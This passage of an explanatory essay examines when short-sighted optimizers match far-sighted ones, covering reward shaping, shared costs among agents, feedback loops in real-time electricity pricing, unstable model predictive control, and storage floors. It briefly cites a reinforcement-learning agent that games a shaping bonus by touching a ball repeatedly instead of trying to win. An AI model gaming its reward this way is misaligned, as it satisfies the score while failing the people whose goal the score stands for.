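A myopic optimizer and a far-sighted one make the same choice whenever the continuation value, *γ · E[V(s′)]*, is the same for every action. *Optimizing Patient Transitions to Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2022) uses this fact in a proof about where hospitals should send patients who are ready to leave. If today's decision doesn't change the chance that a nursing facility will have room tomorrow, the expected future cost is the same whatever the hospital does, so the best choice for today is also the best choice overall.

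Knowledge can carry over from one period to the next, just as energy or fish can. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes* (2017) lists cases in which a myopic rule is optimal for tracking a quantity that changes at random, including when each value is independent of the last and when the next value is already certain. In both cases, today's observation gives no useful information about tomorrow. By contrast, the pricing programs that never learned to undercut would have improved an estimate by trying a lower price. But they would have used that estimate only later, and a seller that ignores the future gives the improvement no value.

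A myopic optimizer also chooses well if its immediate reward already includes the later effect. A designer can arrange this through reward shaping, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes as

*r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*

where *Φ* is a score that the designer gives each state. If *Φ* equals the true value *V*, a one-step agent maximizes *r + γV(s′) − V(s)*. The term *V(s)* is the same for every action, so the agent makes the far-sighted choice. In California's 2026 proposal, the price that owners put on leftover energy would play the same role.

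*EvIL* (2024), a paper on imitation learning, describes shaping as a way to shorten the effective planning horizon without changing which strategy is best. That guarantee holds only for an agent that plans to the end of the run. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it, so a badly chosen *Φ* only slows a far-sighted agent's learning. A myopic agent doesn't count the later deduction, so it follows *Φ* even when *Φ* is wrong.

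Other bonuses can mislead even far-sighted agents. In the overview's example, a soccer player earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Where neither condition holds, the loss from myopia may still have a limit. *Stochastic Depletion Problems* (2008) proves that for one class of problems of using up a limited stock, the myopic rule earns at least half of the best possible total. The proof assumes, among other things, that the reward for using the stock doesn't rise over time. Electricity prices rise in the evening, so the guarantee doesn't cover the battery in the opening example, which saved $8,000 of a possible $90,000, about 9%.

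### Ten agents and a shared cost

With several agents, an action can also change what the others receive, and a selfish agent ignores that effect however far ahead it plans. Suppose ten agents can each take one unit that is worth 1 to the taker now. Every unit taken reduces the group's total payoff in the next period by 3, split equally among the ten, so each agent loses 0.3 for every unit that anyone takes. If all ten take one, each gains 1 and later loses 3.

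| Agent | What it counts for one unit | Takes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic and selfish | 1 | Yes |
| Myopic, counts everyone | 1 | Yes |
| Far-sighted and selfish | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | Yes |
| Far-sighted, counts everyone | 1 − 3 = −2 | No |
| Myopic and selfish, pays a charge of 3 today | 1 − 3 = −2 | No |

Of the 3 units of harm that each agent ignores, it ignores 0.3 because it is short-sighted and 2.7 because it is selfish. Giving all ten agents perfect foresight would therefore make them account for only a tenth of the harm. If they cared about one another but had no foresight, they would still account for none of it, because all of it occurs in the next period.

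With *n* agents and discount factor *γ*, a selfish agent holds back only if its own share of the later cost exceeds 1:

*3γ/n > 1, or n < 3γ*

Even an agent that values the future fully, with *γ* = 1, holds back only if there are fewer than three agents. With two, each bears 1.5 of the cost. With three, each bears exactly 1 and has no reason to choose either way. (The threat of retaliation could restrain larger groups, as in the fishery, but here the agents choose once.)

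Any charge above 1 would stop these agents, but the right charge is still 3, because some agents may value the unit more than others, and one that values it at 5 should take it. Far-sighted selfish agents should pay only 2.7, since they already count the other 0.3. If they had to pay 3, an agent that valued the unit at 3.1 would refuse it, even though taking it would have gained the group 0.1.

Harm therefore requires an action that changes something lasting and a score that leaves out part of that change, whether the part that falls on the agent later or the part that falls on others. The action also has to happen often enough to use up the system's margin before anyone outside can respond. Real margins make the problem harder than it is in the example, because one more unit often does no harm until the margin runs out and enormous harm afterwards.

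### Prices that chase demand

A charge is also a signal that many agents respond to at once, and their response can change the next charge. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyzes this loop for households and businesses that pay the wholesale price of electricity. In the simplest version of its model, the grid operator assumes that demand in the next period will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of the last unit needed to meet it. Consumers then buy the amount that suits them best at that price in that period, and the operator uses the new demand to set the next price.

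Whether prices settle depends on *θ*, the ratio of consumers' elasticity to producers'. Elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If consumers' elasticity is 0.6 and producers' is 0.5, *θ* is 1.2. A 1% rise in price then cuts demand by 0.6%, which lowers the next price by 1.2%. Demand then rises, the following price is about 1.44% too high, and the swings keep growing. If consumers' elasticity is 0.4 instead, *θ* is 0.8 and the swings fade.

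Roozbehani and colleagues prove that prices settle if *θ* stays below 1 at every price. They also derive an upper limit on the market's volatility under continuing random shocks. This limit is proportional to 1/(1 − *θ*), so it is five times as high when *θ* is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

They also simulated single days with a new price every five minutes. In one market, where only 7.5% of average demand did not respond to the price, real-time pricing made prices about 51 times as volatile. In another, where 70% of demand did not respond and costs rose less steeply, it made demand 2.3 times as volatile. Better forecasts from past demand helped little. When *θ* was above 1.05, forecasts that combined several earlier periods could not steady the market from every starting point.

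The swings in this case come from consumers all reacting together to a price based on old demand, not from short-sightedness. These consumers can't store electricity and are each too small to move the price, so one that planned a week ahead would buy the same amounts. The model leaves out congested power lines and limits on plants' capacity, so it shows that this feedback loop is possible but doesn't predict how large the swings would be on a real grid.

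Staggering the responses can break the loop. Suppose only a share *φ* of consumers adjust in each period, while the rest buy what they bought before. Near the price at which the market would settle, each deviation in demand is then

*1 − φ(1 + θ)*

times the last one. With *θ* = 1.5 and everyone adjusting, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow. With half of them adjusting, it is −0.25 and the swings nearly vanish after three rounds. Any share below 80% is enough in this case. Roozbehani and colleagues similarly expect that a limit on how fast consumers can change their demand would steady the market. They add that fast responses might be worth having when supply itself is erratic.

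### Short windows and unstable plans

Control engineers have studied short planning windows for decades under the name model predictive control, which works like rolling-window dispatch. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) gives the main reassuring result. If the controller can always return the system to its target at a total cost proportional to how far away it is, some finite window is long enough to make the system settle there. As the window grows, the total cost approaches what it would be with unlimited foresight.

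A window that is too short can destabilize even a simple system that would settle if left alone, such as a set of water tanks. Lengthening the window does not always help, and it can make a stable system unstable.

A controller can do damage while its score looks perfect. In an invented example, a treatment lowers a patient's reading by one unit per dose now and raises it by two units per dose in the next period. Without treatment, the reading would be one unit too high in the first period and correct afterwards. A controller that looks one period ahead gives a dose of 1, then needs a dose of 2 to cancel the rebound, then 4, and in the tenth period 512. These doses keep the reading exactly right in every period.

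Looking ten periods ahead doesn't help, because the controller can always cancel the last rebound in its window with a dose whose own rebound falls outside. It does help to count the dose as a cost. Suppose the controller minimizes

*reading² + w · dose²*

summed over its window. With a one-period window, the doses die away only if *w* is above 1. With two periods, *w* has to exceed about 0.24, and with three about 0.064. A charge on the action and a longer window can therefore partly replace each other. The overview reports a general result of this kind for systems whose first reaction is the opposite of their lasting one: whatever the window's length, the system becomes unstable if the cost on the action is small enough.

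Planners who share a system face a further problem because each has to predict the others. In *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated four players who each assumed that the others looked as far ahead as they did. Three players looked 5 steps ahead. The fourth had a cost of 198 when it looked 6 steps ahead and 1,752 when it looked 400 steps ahead, and the other three also did worse in the second case. A likely reason is that the fourth player expected 400-step plans from opponents who were making 5-step ones.

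Too little foresight was also dangerous, because the system became unstable when the fourth player looked only 2 steps ahead. These figures come from one numerical example, which proves that extra foresight can hurt everyone but not that it usually does.

Wrong models of the other optimizers can also be enough to cause harm. In *Stability Despite Misalignment* (2026), two planners look three steps ahead and control a system that would return to zero if neither acted. Each uses a wrong model of the other's costs. The system would settle if both planners used the same model, whichever of the two it was. When each uses its own, the system moves away from zero and comes to rest about 309 units from it.

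Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026), in *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games*, propose a central filter that corrects the plan the players would choose together. It changes the plan only as much as needed for the system to move toward its resting point by at least a set fraction at each step. They prove that such a correction always exists for a class of systems that are stable when left alone, and that any player's possible gain from departing from the corrected plan shrinks to zero as the system settles. But someone has to know every player's objective and have the power to overrule the players, which is realistic for a grid operator and much less so for a market of AI agents owned by different companies.

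### Five repairs

| Repair | Gap it closes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Longer windows | An agent's own later costs | Forecasts are wrong, agents misjudge one another, and costs to others remain |
| Charges for future scarcity | Later costs and costs to others, if the charge includes both | Nobody knows the right amount, and everyone responds to it at once |
| Hard floors | Use of a reserve before people need it | The floor still holds energy back when they do |
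| Halts | Neither, but they interrupt the loop | Agents rush to act first, or nobody can use the extra time |
| Staggered or randomized responses | Harm from acting at the same moment | Help arrives more slowly, and the total may still be too large |

**Longer windows** help only when the forecasts in them are accurate enough. *Model predictive controllers for reduction of mechanical fatigue in wind farms* (2015) simulated a wind farm with three turbines and found that windows of two or three steps performed best, because wind forecasts further ahead were inaccurate. Wrong forecasts can also cost battery owners money, as they did for plant B in the ramp example. *On the Impact of Alternative Settlement Rules for State-of-Charge-Limited Resources* (2026) describes how a battery may have to charge at a higher price than its owner wanted to pay, because the dispatch program forecasts higher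 prices that never come.

Charges can close both gaps, as in the ten-agent example, but someone has to calculate them. *The Theory of Storage in a Power System with Stochastic Demand* (2025) derives the basic storage rule of comparing today's price with the discounted price expected in the next period. That expected price falls as the grid stores more energy, so the right charge for one battery depends on what all the others do. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (2025) points out that calculating a battery's exact opportunity cost would take perfect foresight of net load, so nobody can know it in practice.

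A single price for everyone often isn't enough either. The earlier proof showed that, under common conditions, no uniform price gives every plant a reason to follow a rolling-window plan. Chen, Tong and Guo (2021) extend it to batteries in *Pricing Energy Storage in Real-time Market*. They also show that the side payments needed as a result give owners a reason to misstate their costs. They propose adjusting each battery's energy price according to the value of its stored energy. This splits the long plan into one-period problems, so a battery that maximizes its profit in each period does what the plan requires.

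The result holds no matter how wrong the forecasts are, as long as no battery is large enough to move prices. But it concerns only incentives, so if the forecast is bad, the batteries will still follow a bad plan.

**Hard floors** don't require anyone to put a price on scarcity, but their timing matters a great deal. Li, Moreira and colleagues (2026) tested them in *State-of-Charge Targets for Storage Participation in Two-Settlement Markets*, using a model based on California's grid, with 164 storage plants and a real-time program that looked one hour ahead. They simulated a summer week with up to 11% more demand and 25% less solar power than usual. Without floors, the grid failed to serve 19,664 megawatt-hours of demand. When the operator recalculated a floor for each plant every hour, looking up to a day ahead, unserved demand fell 84% to 3,063 megawatt-hours. With one hourly floor for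 the whole fleet, it was 5,061.

Storage floors fixed the day before could increase unserved demand. On a representative day under the same conditions, they raised average storage between 4 and 8 p.m. from 34,270 to 50,270 megawatt-hours, but unserved demand in those hours almost doubled, from 1,159 to 2,293 megawatt-hours. At 6 p.m., only 137 of the 53,320 megawatt-hours in storage were above the floors.

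A plant at its floor, the minimum energy it must hold, can release energy only as fast as the floor falls. If a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours and its floor stays at 100 for the next 15 minutes, it can release nothing. If the floor drops to 75, it can release 25. California's minimum-charge rule in September 2022 failed differently, because the five-minute program accounted for the floor too late.

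Ramp requirements are also floors, but they protect the ability to change output rather than a stock of energy. In the ramping product design that Chen and colleagues studied, the requirement covers 95% of expected forecast errors. It leaves out the rarest and largest errors, which are the most likely to cause a serious shortage.

Halts suit markets better than power grids, because a grid has to meet demand continuously and pausing trading doesn't recharge empty batteries. Even in markets, halts may backfire through the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt and push prices toward the level that triggers it.

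**Staggering or randomizing responses** helps when the harm comes from agents acting at the same time, as it did when identical agents all sent their jobs to one server. It would not help the ten agents, because the group loses 3 for each unit taken, no matter when someone takes it.

### Who supplies the foresight

Charges and floors let the agents stay short-sighted because whoever sets those charges and floors looks ahead for them. In MONA, the overseer does this through its approval. The safety of the whole system then depends on whether that person or program is competent and trustworthy.

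Li and colleagues' results show how much competence this can take. Their operator set the hourly floors using three scenarios for the coming hours, one of which was the crisis that actually occurred. The 84% reduction is therefore what floors can achieve when the operator has anticipated the crisis. An operator who had left it out might have set the floors too low or released the energy too soon.

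When one official forecasts the cost of a unit for everyone, an error in that forecast affects every agent. If ten far-sighted agents that cared about the group each estimated the cost separately, some would probably get it wrong and take a unit. If the official estimates the cost at 0.5 when it is actually 3, and sets the charge accordingly, all ten myopic agents take a unit, and the group gains 10 but loses 30.

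An official who keeps the revenue and bears none of the later cost might also set the charge too low on purpose. A charge of 0.99 raises 9.90 because all ten agents take a unit, while a charge of 3 raises nothing because nobody does.
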